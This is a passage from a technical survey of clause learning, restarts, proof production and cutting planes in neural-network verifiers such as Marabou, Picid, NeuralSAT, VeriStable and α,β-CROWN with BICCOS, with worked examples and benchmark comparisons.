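Some of Marabou's deductions cannot be proved by a weighted sum of equations, because they depend on the shape of the ReLU, which is not linear. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou stores such a deduction as a lemma, with the starting limit, the new limit, and the weights that prove the starting limit. Those weights may rely on earlier lemmas.

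Marabou learns many lemmas that turn out to be useless, which makes its proofs very large. Isac and colleagues remove them by working backwards from each dead end:

1. Compute the coefficients of the weighted sum that gives the contradiction.
2. For each variable in the sum, look up what set the limit that the sum uses.
3. If it was a lemma, mark that lemma as needed and repeat the process for its own weights. Consider only older lemmas, so that the search cannot go round in circles.
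4. Delete the lemmas that remain unmarked.

The two-neuron network shows how a correct deduction can be unnecessary. In the branch where x4's neuron is active, the verifier deduced that x3's neuron must be active too, and used both phases to show that x5 ≤ −0.5. But a ReLU's output is never less than its input, in either phase. This gives

x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1 ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3 ≤ −0.5

using only the phase of x4's neuron. The contradiction does not depend on v3, so the backward pass would delete the lemma that fixed it.

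Isac and colleagues then look for lemmas that were used to derive a contradiction but were not needed for it, like the limit on a3 above. The better of the two procedures they tried made proofs 37–82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30–88%, but verification took 7–20% longer.

### Picid: conflict analysis from proofs

Picid, which combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, uses the same backward pass to learn clauses. When the pass reaches a bound that came from a decision, Picid adds the negation of that decision to the clause. It continues through the lemmas until it has found every decision the contradiction depends on.

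Picid's published pseudocode minimises the lemmas but not the decisions. If it used the weights above, it would therefore keep v3 on the path where all three neurons are inactive, whereas the elastic filter would remove v3.

CaDiCaL and Marabou communicate through IPASIR-UP, an interface that lets an outside program take part in a SAT solver's search:

| What happens in CaDiCaL | What Marabou or the code around it does |
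|---|---|
| It assigns phases | Fixes them in the linear problem and tightens the bounds |
| It starts a new decision level | Saves the current state |
| It jumps back | Restores the state saved for that level |
| It asks for implied phases | Returns the phases that the bounds force, one at a time |
| It needs the reason for an implied phase | Returns a reason clause |
| It asks whether there is a conflict | Returns the clause read from the proof, if there is one |
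| It has assigned every phase | Checks whether a counterexample exists |
| It needs a new guess | Scores the neurons by VSIDS combined with other rules |

Unlike bound propagation alone, the reason clauses let CaDiCaL's conflict analysis resolve on a phase that the bounds forced, just as it would on any other forced literal.

Picid's developers compared it with the proof-producing version of Marabou, running each on a single core. The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and the MNIST digit networks, and 30 minutes for Cersyve, a set of small control networks, and SafeNLP, a set of text classifiers. Each cell gives Marabou's result first and Picid's second. The average times cover only queries that every tested version solved.

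| Benchmark | Queries | UNSAT solved | UNSAT time (s) | SAT solved | SAT time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 84 / 98 | 647 / 256 | 40 / 41 | 465 / 200 |
| Cersyve | 20 | 8 / 9 | 253 / 90 | 10 / 9 | 25 / 6 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 204 / 249 | 115 / 19 | 576 / 626 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| MNIST | 540 | 166 / 212 | 336 / 58 | 37 / 30 | 586 / 1,037 |

On UNSAT queries, Picid was 2.5 to 6 times faster on average and solved more in every set. On SAT queries, it solved 50 more from SafeNLP but seven fewer from MNIST, and the MNIST queries it did solve took nearly twice as long.

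DeepCDCL also lost SAT queries on MNIST, and its developers attributed this to the search staying too long in one part of the tree. A parallel version of Picid gives this explanation some support. It divides each query into parts and works on them with 16 cores, and it solved 63 SAT queries on MNIST, though it also had far more computing power. Despite that power, it solved only 200 UNSAT queries, 12 fewer than the single-core version, possibly because its workers do not share learned clauses, so one worker may repeat a conflict that another has already analysed.

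The comparison is a fair test of adding a CDCL solver to proof-producing Marabou, but it does not isolate the effect of shorter clauses. Adding CaDiCaL also changed how the verifier chooses neurons and backtracks, and the developers did not test a version that learns full-path clauses.

Picid is also slow by current standards. It left 41 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries unsolved after 90 minutes each, while three tools in the 2026 competition solved every ACAS Xu query within two minutes. One reason is that every deduction in Picid must come with a proof, and its developers have not yet extended proof production to many of the fast approximate methods that other verifiers use.

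### Why an error spreads further with learning

Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. A total that should be slightly positive may come out slightly negative, causing the verifier to rule out a feasible branch. Without clause learning, this error can make it miss only the counterexamples in that branch.

A wrong learned clause can make the verifier miss counterexamples anywhere in the search. Shortening a clause lets it rule out more phase patterns, which makes a correct clause more useful but also increases the harm from an error. Even in a network with 300 neurons, a clause with two literals rules out a quarter of all phase patterns. A wrong full-path clause is less harmful because it rules out only the branch that the verifier has already abandoned. The SAT solver may also resolve a wrong clause with correct ones and produce more wrong clauses.

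Shortening a clause can also make an error more likely. Replacing a tight limit with a looser one moves the total towards zero, as when dropping v3 raised it from −0.5 to −0.4. A rounding error of 0.4 is implausible in such a small network, but a verifier that keeps dropping limits may bring the total very close to zero.

The weights do not have to be exact, because any weights that make the largest value negative prove that there is no solution, however the verifier found them. A checker can therefore take Marabou's rounded weights, recompute the largest value with exact fractions, and accept the contradiction if the result is still negative.

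Picid's developers ran such a checker on its proofs. The checker accepted all the SafeNLP and MNIST proofs that it finished checking, and 97 of the 98 from ACAS Xu. The remaining ACAS Xu proof had a hole, meaning a step that the verifier could not justify. The results were worse on Cersyve, because both Picid and Marabou were numerically unstable on some of its queries. Of the proofs for Picid's nine UNSAT answers there, six were valid, two had holes, and one was rejected.

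On one Cersyve query, Picid returned UNSAT although Marabou had found a counterexample. Picid's proof had holes, each corresponding to a part of the search that Picid closed without a valid argument. If every other step is correct, any counterexample must lie in one of those parts, so the holes showed where to look for the mistake.

Of the 514 proofs with a verdict, 510 (99.2%) were valid, although the developers put the figure above 99.9%. Another 54 UNSAT answers had no verdict. Picid settled some of these queries during preprocessing, which produces no proof, and some checks ran out of time or memory.

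### Joining the SAT steps and the arithmetic

A proof from Picid has to justify both the arithmetic and the SAT solver's reasoning. Picid writes it in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, in which most steps consist of a clause and the rule that produced it. Simplified, a proof for the two-neuron network could look like this:

1. Assume the network's equations, the limits on the inputs, and the condition x5 > −0.25. Assume also that each neuron is in one of its two phases.
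2. Derive the clause v4 by arithmetic. If x4's neuron is inactive, x5 is at most −1, which contradicts the query.
3. Derive the clause ¬v4 by arithmetic. If x4's neuron is active, x5 is at most −0.5, which also contradicts the query.
4. Resolve v4 with ¬v4 to get the empty clause.

Steps 2 and 3 list the inequalities they use and their weights, so the checker only has to multiply and add. Step 4 is ordinary resolution. In larger proofs, the bound lemmas and the clauses that CaDiCaL learns also appear as derived steps, and the last step is always the empty clause.

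The checker, Carcara, is a separate program that other researchers wrote for SMT proofs in general. It uses exact arithmetic and doesn't depend on how Picid searches. Clause learning also made the proofs quicker to check. On ACAS Xu, Carcara took an average of 173 seconds for Picid's proofs and 566 for Marabou's, and it was also faster on Picid's proofs in the other three sets.

### Proofs that leave work for the checker

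NeuralSAT produces much less detailed proofs. Its proof format comes from Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, who also added it to α,β-CROWN. A proof in this format is a tree that records only the phases on the path to each dead end, with no weights. In their small example, the tree has four leaves:

- neuron 4 inactive
- neuron 4 active, neuron 2 inactive
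- neurons 4, 2 and 1 active
- neurons 4 and 2 active, neuron 1 inactive

The checker first confirms that every split has both phases, so that the leaves cover all phase patterns. For each leaf, it then builds an exact model of the network with those phases fixed and uses Gurobi to test whether a counterexample exists.

Because of this, a proof doesn't depend on how the verifier reached a dead end, so NeuralSAT can use fast bounding methods that would be hard to describe step by step. The checker also doesn't rely on any learned clause being correct. If a wrong clause made the verifier miss a counterexample, that counterexample would still be in one of the leaves, and Gurobi should find it there.

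The drawback is that the checker has to solve each leaf again as a smaller verification problem. According to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, NeuralSAT's trees had 95 leaves on average, and the average leaf left 601 neurons for Gurobi to decide. Trees from α,β-CROWN averaged 230 leaves, with 414 neurons left to decide in the average leaf.

The checker uses two main shortcuts. It first stabilises neurons, as VeriStable does, so that Gurobi has fewer phases to decide. After confirming a leaf, it also checks the leaf's parent. If the parent has no counterexample either, the checker can skip the rest of the parent's subtree. Together, the two shortcuts raised the number of problems solved by 46%.

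NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 of 400 UNSAT test problems, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. Each pair had 1,000 seconds per problem for verification and checking together, so part of the gap comes from Marabou's slower verification. Duong and colleagues also compared the checkers alone, on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. The longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

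But their checker relies on Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could make the checker accept a wrong proof. Picid's developers expect NeuralSAT to be faster than Picid, and present Picid's more detailed proofs as its advantage.

### Checking the checker

A checker can have bugs too. The first checker for Marabou's proofs was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers, so it could make the same kind of rounding error as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* replaces it with a checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and its developers proved in Imandra that whenever it accepts a proof of UNSAT, the query has no solution.

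Proving the checker correct required only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that if suitable weights exist, there is no solution. The checker never has to find the weights itself, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether they exist whenever there is no solution.

This extra certainty makes checking slower. On two sets of queries, the Imandra checker took on average about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. It checks Marabou's proof trees, which contain splits, lemmas and weights but no learned clauses. Carcara can check the learned clauses in Picid's proofs, but nobody has formally verified Carcara.

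## What do clause learning and restarts gain on large networks?

An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, but an image classifier can have tens of thousands. NeuralSAT brought clause learning to networks of that size. The largest network in its first published tests, in 2023, had 62,464 neurons.

### A CDCL loop around fast bounds

NeuralSAT has all the main parts of a CDCL solver: unit propagation, conflict analysis, backjumping, learned clauses and restarts. It differs from Planet mainly in its theory solver, which relies more on bound propagation than on linear programs. It solves a linear program after each decision, but this program leaves out the ReLUs of all open neurons, so it can detect few dead ends early in the search. On a large network, NeuralSAT therefore has to detect most dead ends from the bounds. It computes these with LiRPA, a library that α,β-CROWN also uses, and runs it on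 a graphics processor if the network is large.

Duong and colleagues explain how the solver analyzes a conflict when unit propagation makes a clause false. It resolves that clause with the stored reasons, as any SAT solver would. But when the bounds reveal a dead end, there is no false clause to start from. This causes no difficulty in the paper's two-neuron example, because the solver has made only one decision. For longer paths, the description of the algorithm includes nothing like Planet's elastic filter. Without a similar method, NeuralSAT can learn only full-path clauses, which have no effect in the rest of the same search tree.

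### Choosing neurons by their effect on the bounds

SAT solvers that use VSIDS branch on variables that took part in recent conflicts. NeuralSAT instead uses Filtered Smart Branching, a rule from branch-and-bound verifiers. It quickly estimates how splitting each open neuron would change the bounds on the network's output, then picks the neuron whose split seems to bring the bounds closest to a proof.

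It picks the first value to try at random, so it has no counterpart to phase saving. This probably matters little on an UNSAT query, because the search has to rule out both phases anyway.

Choosing neurons this way can reduce the benefit of clause learning, because it avoids some of the irrelevant splits that learned clauses would otherwise compensate for. The three-neuron network from earlier computes y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + 0.1·ReLU(x3), and the query asks for y ≥ 0.5. Initially, y is at most 2.1. Making neuron 1 or neuron 2 inactive lowers this limit to 1.1, while making neuron 3 inactive lowers it only to 2.0. A verifier that compares these numbers splits on neurons 1 and 2 first. When both are inactive, it reaches the dead end without splitting on neuron 3, and the full-path clause is v1 ∨ v2, which cannot be shortened. The estimates will not always be this good in a real network.

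A verifier can also learn from experience which neurons to split. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a rule for choosing neurons when there are many related queries about one network. They report substantially lower average times and fewer iterations than with modern splitting rules. The method stores what it learns in this rule rather than in clauses.

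### Restarts with a new order

NeuralSAT restarts after exploring 300 branches or after 50 seconds. It discards all its decisions and the implication graph, keeps the learned clauses, and avoids its previous order of splits. In the 2023 experiments, it could restart at most three times per query.

A modern SAT solver may restart hundreds of times per second, and it usually returns to almost the same part of the search space. NeuralSAT's restarts are designed to move the search to a different part, so they are more like the independent attempts that Gomes, Selman and Kautz studied in 1998, except that NeuralSAT keeps the learned clauses from one attempt to the next.

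But few clauses can carry over. Each of the first three attempts explores at most about 300 branches, and each branch yields at most one conflict, so the last attempt starts with at most about 900 learned clauses, while a SAT solver may learn millions. If the 50 seconds count from the start of each attempt, the last attempt also begins within about 150 seconds, which leaves it more than nine tenths of the 1,800-second limit used in the main test.

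### The test on 60 image queries

To measure the effect of restarts, Duong and colleagues needed queries that require a long search. They used a program to generate 42 variants of a network trained on CIFAR images, with different numbers and sizes of layers and between 9,000 and 49,000 neurons. They combined the variants with 39 robustness properties and removed every query that α,β-CROWN or another verifier, MN-BaB, could settle within 20 seconds. Sixty queries remained, all UNSAT.

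NeuralSAT proved 58 of the 60 queries with restarts and 38 without them, an increase of 53%. Restarts also reduced the median number of iterations by 11% and decisions by 9%. The ten easiest queries took longer with restarts because NeuralSAT repeated some of its work.

Duong and colleagues present this as evidence for the combination of clause learning and restarts, but both versions learned clauses:

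| | With restarts | Without restarts |
|---|---|---|
| With clause learning | 58 proved | 38 proved |
| Without clause learning | not tested | not tested |

The result therefore shows that restarts help a verifier that learns clauses, but not how much the clauses contribute. Duong and colleagues argue that later attempts moved faster because they could use clauses from earlier ones, and that restarting without clauses would amount to rerunning the verifier with a different random seed, with limited benefit. They did not test this, and the 1998 experiments give a reason to doubt it, since restarts and randomness made a solver that learned no clauses far faster on a planning problem. If unlucky early splits can trap NeuralSAT too, it might have solved many of the 20 queries by restarting with a new split order, even without learned clauses.

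The drop in decisions also doesn't show that the learned clauses helped, since a lucky new decision order would reduce the count too. How many phases the clauses forced, or how many branches they closed, would be a more direct measure, but the paper reports neither.

### NeuralSAT and its rivals in 2023

Duong and colleagues also compared NeuralSAT with leading tools from the 2021 and 2022 competitions. The table shows how many UNSAT queries each tool proved. A dash means the paper lists no result. Marabou has no result on CIFAR because it reported errors.

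| Tool | ACAS Xu | MNIST | CIFAR, standard set | ResNet | CIFAR, the 60 hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per network | 300 | 500–1,500 | 17,000–62,000 | 11,000 | 9,000–49,000 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 56 | 148 | 49 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | 137 | 34 | 144 | 38 | 58 |
| MN-BaB | 105 | 36 | 145 | 34 | 47 |
| nnenum | 139 | 39 | 50 | – | – |
| Marabou (2021) | 138 | 35 | – | – | – |

NeuralSAT came second overall, a strong result for a new tool without any tuning. The developers of α,β-CROWN had adjusted an average of ten settings for each set of queries. But α,β-CROWN did not learn clauses, and it proved at least as many queries as NeuralSAT in every set. Both tools used the same library for their bounds, which probably explains much of what they had in common on large networks.

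Duong and colleagues see support for clause learning in the comparison with Marabou, which did not learn clauses at the time. Marabou did slightly better than NeuralSAT on small networks but failed with an error on the large ones, and they suggest that large networks give clause learning enough time to help. The error is weak evidence for this, since it doesn't show how long Marabou's search would have taken. The small networks are also a poor test. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT splits the ranges of the five inputs, so clauses over phases have little chance to help.

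NeuralSAT also found more counterexamples than any other tool, 136 against 133 for α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT runs two standard attacks before its search, and the paper does not report how many of the counterexamples came from the attacks. No tool gave a wrong answer in these tests. According to the NeuralSAT repository, however, bugs led to unsound results in the 2023 competition, and the developers later fixed them.

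### How much does a clause with 16 literals rule out?

Duong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why clause learning should work better as networks grow. In a network with n neurons, a clause with c literals rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ phase patterns. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses had 16 literals on average, and a clause of that length rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns.

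The number is correct, but it is large only because the network has 2⁶²⁴⁶⁴ patterns in total. The clause has 16 literals, so it rules out 2⁻¹⁶ of them, or one in 65,536. A clause of that length rules out the same fraction in a network with 300 neurons. Ruling out every pattern would take at least 65,536 such clauses, however many neurons the network has.

Counting patterns is also misleading because many of them match no input. In the two-neuron network, the clause ¬v4 ∨ v3 rules out a quarter of all patterns but no inputs. In a robustness query, many neurons may be stable throughout the small input region. Any pattern that gives one of these neurons the wrong phase is impossible from the start, so excluding it gains nothing.

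The effect on running time depends on how many subproblems the verifier no longer has to bound. A clause with 16 literals can force a phase only in a branch where 15 of the literals are already false. How often that happens depends on the order of splits and the depth of the search, and the size of the network determines neither.

An average of 16 literals does not show that NeuralSAT shortened its clauses, either. A path with 16 decisions yields a full-path clause with 16 literals, and the paper does not report how many decisions the failed paths contained, so readers cannot compare clause length with path length.

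### VeriStable: both phases at once

In VeriStable, their 2024 extension of NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues changed the search so that it no longer has to choose which phase to try first. VeriStable keeps a list of partial phase assignments, each of which is one open branch of the search tree, and works in rounds:

1. It takes up to 4,000 assignments from the list.
2. For each of them, in parallel, it runs unit propagation with the learned clauses and computes bounds. In some rounds it also stabilises neurons.
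3. If an assignment turns out to be a dead end, it learns a clause.
4. Otherwise it picks a neuron to split and puts two new assignments on the list, one for each phase.

If the list is empty, the answer is UNSAT. If some assignment covers every neuron and passes the checks, the answer is SAT.

In each round, VeriStable extends every selected branch by one split. The parallel tasks therefore take about the same time, and VeriStable avoids much of the coordination that makes parallel SAT solving difficult. At the end of the round, it pools the new clauses so that all branches can use them in the next round.

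VeriStable never has to backtrack, because the opposite phase is already on the list. For the same reason, it cannot backjump, so learned clauses can save work only through unit propagation. The paper's example shows that this may save little. In a network with four hidden neurons, VeriStable splits on one neuron and processes both phases together. It rules out the branch where the neuron is inactive, by a margin of just 0.0001, and learns that the neuron must be active. The neuron is already active in the only remaining branch, so the clause has no effect unless VeriStable restarts with a new tree.

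VeriStable restarts after processing a certain number of assignments, or when the list of open assignments grows too long. A long list is a plausible sign of a bad order of splits, since splits are creating branches faster than the bounds can close them. Like NeuralSAT, VeriStable keeps the learned clauses when it restarts and tries a different order.

### How the twelvefold gain divides

To test stabilisation, Duong and colleagues ran VeriStable with several combinations of its techniques on 51 digit queries, all UNSAT. With all its techniques on, VeriStable solved twelve times as many queries as NeuralSAT. The average times count a query that reached the time limit as 900 seconds.

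| Version | Queries solved, out of 51 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

How much each technique helps depends on which others are already on. Parallel search lets plain NeuralSAT solve 10 more queries, or 32 more if stabilisation is on. Stabilisation adds only 2 by itself, but 31 on top of parallel search with restarts. Restarts add 3 queries to parallel search and 10 to parallel search with stabilisation. Adding parallel search first, then stabilisation, then restarts multiplies the number of solved queries by 3.5, 2.7 and 1.3 in turn.

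Restarts thus account for the smallest part of the gain, and their effect is smaller than the 53% from 2023. Duong and colleagues did not test restarts without parallel search because, they say, the two are meant to work together. They present restarts as VeriStable's addition to NeuralSAT, but the 2023 version already had them, so the baseline in the table presumably ran without them. Every version learned clauses, so this experiment does not measure what the clauses contribute.

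Restarts also slowed some queries. With restarts added to parallel search, three more queries finished before the time limit, which by itself should have lowered the average time. Instead, the average rose from 713 to 741 seconds. Duong and colleagues attribute this to the time the three additional queries spent on abandoned attempts. That cannot be the whole reason, because each of those queries had counted as 900 seconds without restarts, so some of the other queries must have become slower. With stabilisation also on, restarts lowered the average, but the easier queries still took longer.

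VeriStable also proved more queries than α,β-CROWN across six sets, 440 to 432. The whole difference comes from the set of 51 digit queries, of which VeriStable proved 48 and α,β-CROWN 40. Each proved 392 queries in the other five sets combined. Duong and colleagues made the digit set hard by leaving out every query that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could settle quickly, but this also removed the queries on which those two tools are strongest. The set is therefore good for comparing versions of VeriStable but less fair for comparing VeriStable with other tools.

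### What remains in later versions

The developers merged VeriStable's techniques into NeuralSAT for the 2024 competition. In their entry for *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, they credit stabilisation, parallel search and restarts with a significant improvement.

All of these were still in place a year later, along with clause learning. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *NeuralSAT*, a paper from 2025 about the tool itself, describe two additions. For networks with many outputs, NeuralSAT now handles several output conditions at once and accepts looser bounds to save memory. For small fully connected networks, it first tries to solve the whole query as a mixed-integer program, and starts the clause-learning search only if that fails. They ran the new version and the 2024 version on twelve sets of competition queries, with 500 seconds per query:

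| Set | UNSAT proved, 2024 version | UNSAT proved, 2025 version | Addition credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 98 | 122 | Handling of many outputs |
| Tiny ImageNet | 102 | 139 | Handling of many outputs |
| SafeNLP | 378 | 411 | Mixed-integer program |
| The nine other sets | 623 | 624 | – |

Of the 95 additional proofs, 94 come from the three sets where these additions caused the improvement. On SafeNLP, the improvement comes from avoiding the clause-learning search. With these changes, NeuralSAT proved 1,296 queries, compared with 1,298 for α,β-CROWN. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN proved only 892, so NeuralSAT had a clear advantage for users who do not want to tune a verifier.

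The 2025 paper has no test with clause learning or restarts switched off. In it, Duong and colleagues say they were considering a SAT rule for choosing neurons in NeuralSAT. The rule moves the variables of each learned clause to the front of a queue, which would let conflicts guide the search for the first time.

Another large gain from the same project also came from something other than clause learning and restarts. Duong et al. (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split a query into a series of smaller ones and pass each to an existing verifier. They compute assumptions to connect the parts and refine any that are too loose. On 140 properties of seven networks, this method verified nearly seven times as many as leading verifiers did.

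The search itself seems to have changed little since then. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still describe NeuralSAT as a combination of CDCL and bound propagation, and they list the same version of its code as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) does. Judging by their titles, the 2026 papers they cite for the tool deal with new ways of computing bounds, other kinds of robustness, language models and reinforcement learning.

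## Do learned clauses help verifiers that bound many subproblems at once?

In the 2023 tests, α,β-CROWN proved at least as many queries as NeuralSAT in every set, although it learned no clauses. Its main advantage is bounding large batches of subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Its developers have since found a way to use learned clauses in such batches and tested the tool with and without them.

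### How α,β-CROWN bounds a subproblem

CROWN, the bound propagation method behind the tool, replaces each open ReLU with two straight lines. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line passes through zero and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. To find an upper limit on the output, CROWN works backwards through the layers, using the upper line for neurons that raise the output and the lower line for neurons that reduce it. The result is a linear formula in the inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to compute because it occurs with each input at one end of its range.

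Every slope gives a correct bound, but some give tighter bounds. In the two-neuron network, a slope of 0 for x3 gives x5 ≤ 1, a slope of 1 gives about x5 ≤ 0.17, and a slope of 2/3 gives x5 ≤ 0, the best that the triangle relaxation allows. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing all of them a little in the direction that improves the bound.

The β stands for a second set of adjustable numbers, one multiplier for each split. In the branch where x4's neuron is active, the inputs satisfy x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0. Suppose the verifier is computing a lower bound on the input of x3's neuron, −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1. Over the whole input box, the minimum is −0.5. If β ≥ 0, then β(x1 + x2 − 1) is never negative in this branch, so subtracting it never raises the expression, and the minimum of the difference is still a correct lower bound. With β = 0.5, the x2 terms cancel and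 leave 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5, the same bound that shrinking the box gave earlier.

A poorly chosen multiplier makes the bound loose but still valid, so the verifier can stop adjusting the multiplier at any time. It doesn't need a linear programming solver.

This calculation runs inside an ordinary branch-and-bound loop that works in rounds, much like VeriStable's. In each round, the loop splits one open neuron in every subproblem of a batch, bounds all the new subproblems together, and drops those whose bounds prove the property. The bounding step does the same arithmetic on different numbers for each subproblem, which is the kind of work a GPU does best.

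### Why CDCL is a poor fit

A CDCL solver follows one path at a time, and a learned clause helps on paths it has not explored yet. A batch verifier may already be working on those paths. In the three-neuron network with ten irrelevant neurons added, the short clause v1 ∨ v2 lets a CDCL solver avoid 1,023 of 1,024 conflicts. A verifier that processes all 1,024 phase combinations in one batch reaches all the conflicts in the same round, too early for the clause to prevent any of them.

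Backjumping has no use here either. As in VeriStable, the opposite phase of every split is already on the list of subproblems, so the verifier has no guess to undo.

Unit propagation can run on a GPU, but it is awkward to add because each subproblem has different phases fixed. Different clauses therefore become unit in each subproblem, and the processor has to follow a different chain of implications for each one.

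Sharing clauses also means that the order in which the verifier visits subproblems can affect the total running time. Zhou and colleagues note that the order has no effect in β-CROWN, the basic version, which has multipliers for splits but no shared constraints. There, no subproblem uses anything found in another, so the work is easy to divide, but the verifier can prove the same fact many times.

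### From a clause to a linear inequality

Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS (branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening), shares what the verifier learns in a form that bound propagation can use directly. It starts from the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU, which gives each open neuron a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a neuron with input c between l and u and output d, the encoding adds two constraints to d ≥ 0 and d ≥ c:

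d ≤ uz

d ≤ c − l(1 − z)

The constraints force d = c when z = 1 and d = 0 when z = 0. If z can take any value from 0 to 1, they describe the triangle relaxation.

Suppose a path is a dead end, with the neurons in a set P active and those in a set N inactive. Count how many of these phases an assignment shares, by adding z for each neuron in P and 1 − z for each neuron in N. The count equals |P| + |N| only if the assignment shares all of them. Every other assignment of whole numbers falls short by at least 1, so to exclude the dead end it is enough to require

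(sum of z over P) + (sum of 1 − z over N) ≤ |P| + |N| − 1

Subtracting |N| from both sides gives the general form in the BICCOS paper:

(sum of z over P) − (sum of z over N) ≤ |P| − 1

In the three-neuron network, the failed path had neuron 3 active and neurons 1 and 2 inactive. P contains one neuron, so the full-path clause becomes

z3 − z1 − z2 ≤ 0

The short clause v1 ∨ v2 has nothing in P, which gives −z1 − z2 ≤ −1, or

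z1 + z2 ≥ 1

The second inequality implies the first, because z3 is at most 1. Like the full-path clause, the full-path inequality has no effect in the rest of the same search tree.

In integer programming, an inequality of this kind is called a cutting plane, or cut, because it cuts away fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones.

### What a cut can do that a clause cannot

Unit propagation can't use the clause v1 ∨ v2 until one of the two neurons is set to inactive, but the same clause written as the cut z1 + z2 ≥ 1 can tighten bounds while both neurons are still undecided.

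In the three-neuron network, the inputs of neurons 1 and 2 lie between −1 and 1. The second constraint of the encoding then gives x1 ≥ a1 + z1 − 1 for neuron 1, where a1 is its output, and the same holds for neuron 2. Adding the two gives

x1 + x2 ≥ (a1 + a2) + (z1 + z2) − 2

The query requires y ≥ 0.5, and neuron 3 supplies at most 0.1, so a1 + a2 is at least 0.4. Each output is at most its z, so without the cut, the relaxation only requires z1 + z2 to be at least a1 + a2, and x1 + x2 can be as low as 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 = −1.2. The cut requires z1 + z2 to be at least 1, which raises the lower bound on x1 + x2 to 0.4 + 1 − 2 = −0.6. This bound is exact because the input x1 = 0.4, x2 = −1, x3 = 1 reaches it.

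If the query also required x1 + x2 ≤ −1, the cut would settle the query before the first split. Without the cut, the relaxation would still have a solution, and a verifier that used the clause only for unit propagation would have to split.

A long cut is much weaker than a short one. If ten neurons cannot all be inactive, the cut requires their ten z values to add up to at least 1. Setting each to 0.1 satisfies the cut, so the relaxation can keep every neuron almost inactive. Shortening therefore matters even more for cuts than for clauses.

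α,β-CROWN could already use cuts before BICCOS. An earlier extension, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut its own multiplier, just like a split, and includes it in the bound calculation on the GPU. But GCP-CROWN obtained its cuts from CPLEX, a general mixed-integer solver, which cannot cope with large networks. On the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, which have between 5.4 million and more than 30 million parameters, CPLEX did not even solve the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts at all.

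BICCOS needed one change to GCP-CROWN, because the original formulas did not allow for the z values that each subproblem has already fixed to 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues changed the formulas so that all subproblems share one list of cuts and only the record of fixed phases differs. This avoids rewriting every cut for every subproblem, which would have been slow.

### Shortening with one more bound calculation

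Planet shortens a clause by solving a series of linear programs. BICCOS makes an informed guess about which phases are unnecessary and then checks it with a single bound calculation:

1. Give each phase on the failed path a score, which is how much the output bound improved when the verifier made that split.
2. Keep every phase whose multiplier is positive.
3. Among the phases with a multiplier of zero, drop those with low scores. The experiments put the threshold at the middle of the scores on the path.
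4. Compute the bound again with only the remaining phases. If it still proves the property, add the shorter cut.

A positive multiplier means that the inequality from the split helps the current bound. Zhou and colleagues warn that a multiplier of zero does not prove a phase irrelevant. For example, on the three-neuron path, making neuron 1 inactive sets its output to 0 and adds the inequality x1 ≤ 0, but the multiplier applies only to the inequality. The inequalities on this path contribute nothing to the bound, so all three multipliers are zero, although two of the phases are essential.

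The upper bound on y starts at 2.1. Making neuron 3 active leaves it unchanged, then making neuron 1 inactive lowers it to 1.1, and making neuron 2 inactive lowers it to 0.1. Neuron 3 therefore scores 0, and neurons 1 and 2 score 1 each. When BICCOS drops neuron 3, y is still at most 0.1, so BICCOS adds the constraint z1 + z2 ≥ 1.

The scores can be misleading because they depend on the order of the splits. A split that helps only in combination with a later one gets a low score. The check in step 4 prevents such a mistake from producing a wrong cut, but the verifier then gets no cut from that path. The check also avoids the error that can arise when a filter keeps bounds from one branch, because β-CROWN keeps the bounds it computed for the hidden neurons before the first split.

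The procedure could repeat until the check fails, but Zhou and colleagues ran it only once per path, and only during the first 40 rounds of the search. One pass removes at most about half the phases. If only three of a path's 40 phases matter, the elastic filter could find those three, while BICCOS would keep about 20.

BICCOS also merges cuts. For example, it derives z1 ≤ 0 from z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z1 − z2 ≤ 0. Adding the two cuts gives 2z1 ≤ 1, and z1 must then be 0 because it is a whole number. The same step on clauses is resolution, which derives ¬v1 from ¬v1 ∨ ¬v2 and ¬v1 ∨ v2.

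Zhou and colleagues claim two advantages over verifiers based on CDCL. One is that their cuts tighten bounds in subproblems that have not split on the neurons involved. The other is that CDCL works on Boolean variables and so cannot make full use of the bound calculation to shorten its clauses. The second claim fits NeuralSAT but is too broad, since Planet, DeepCDCL and Picid all use the network's arithmetic to find short clauses. Cuts and CDCL are also compatible, and Zhou and colleagues mention turning a CDCL verifier's clauses into cuts as future work.

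### Searching for short paths and for other trees

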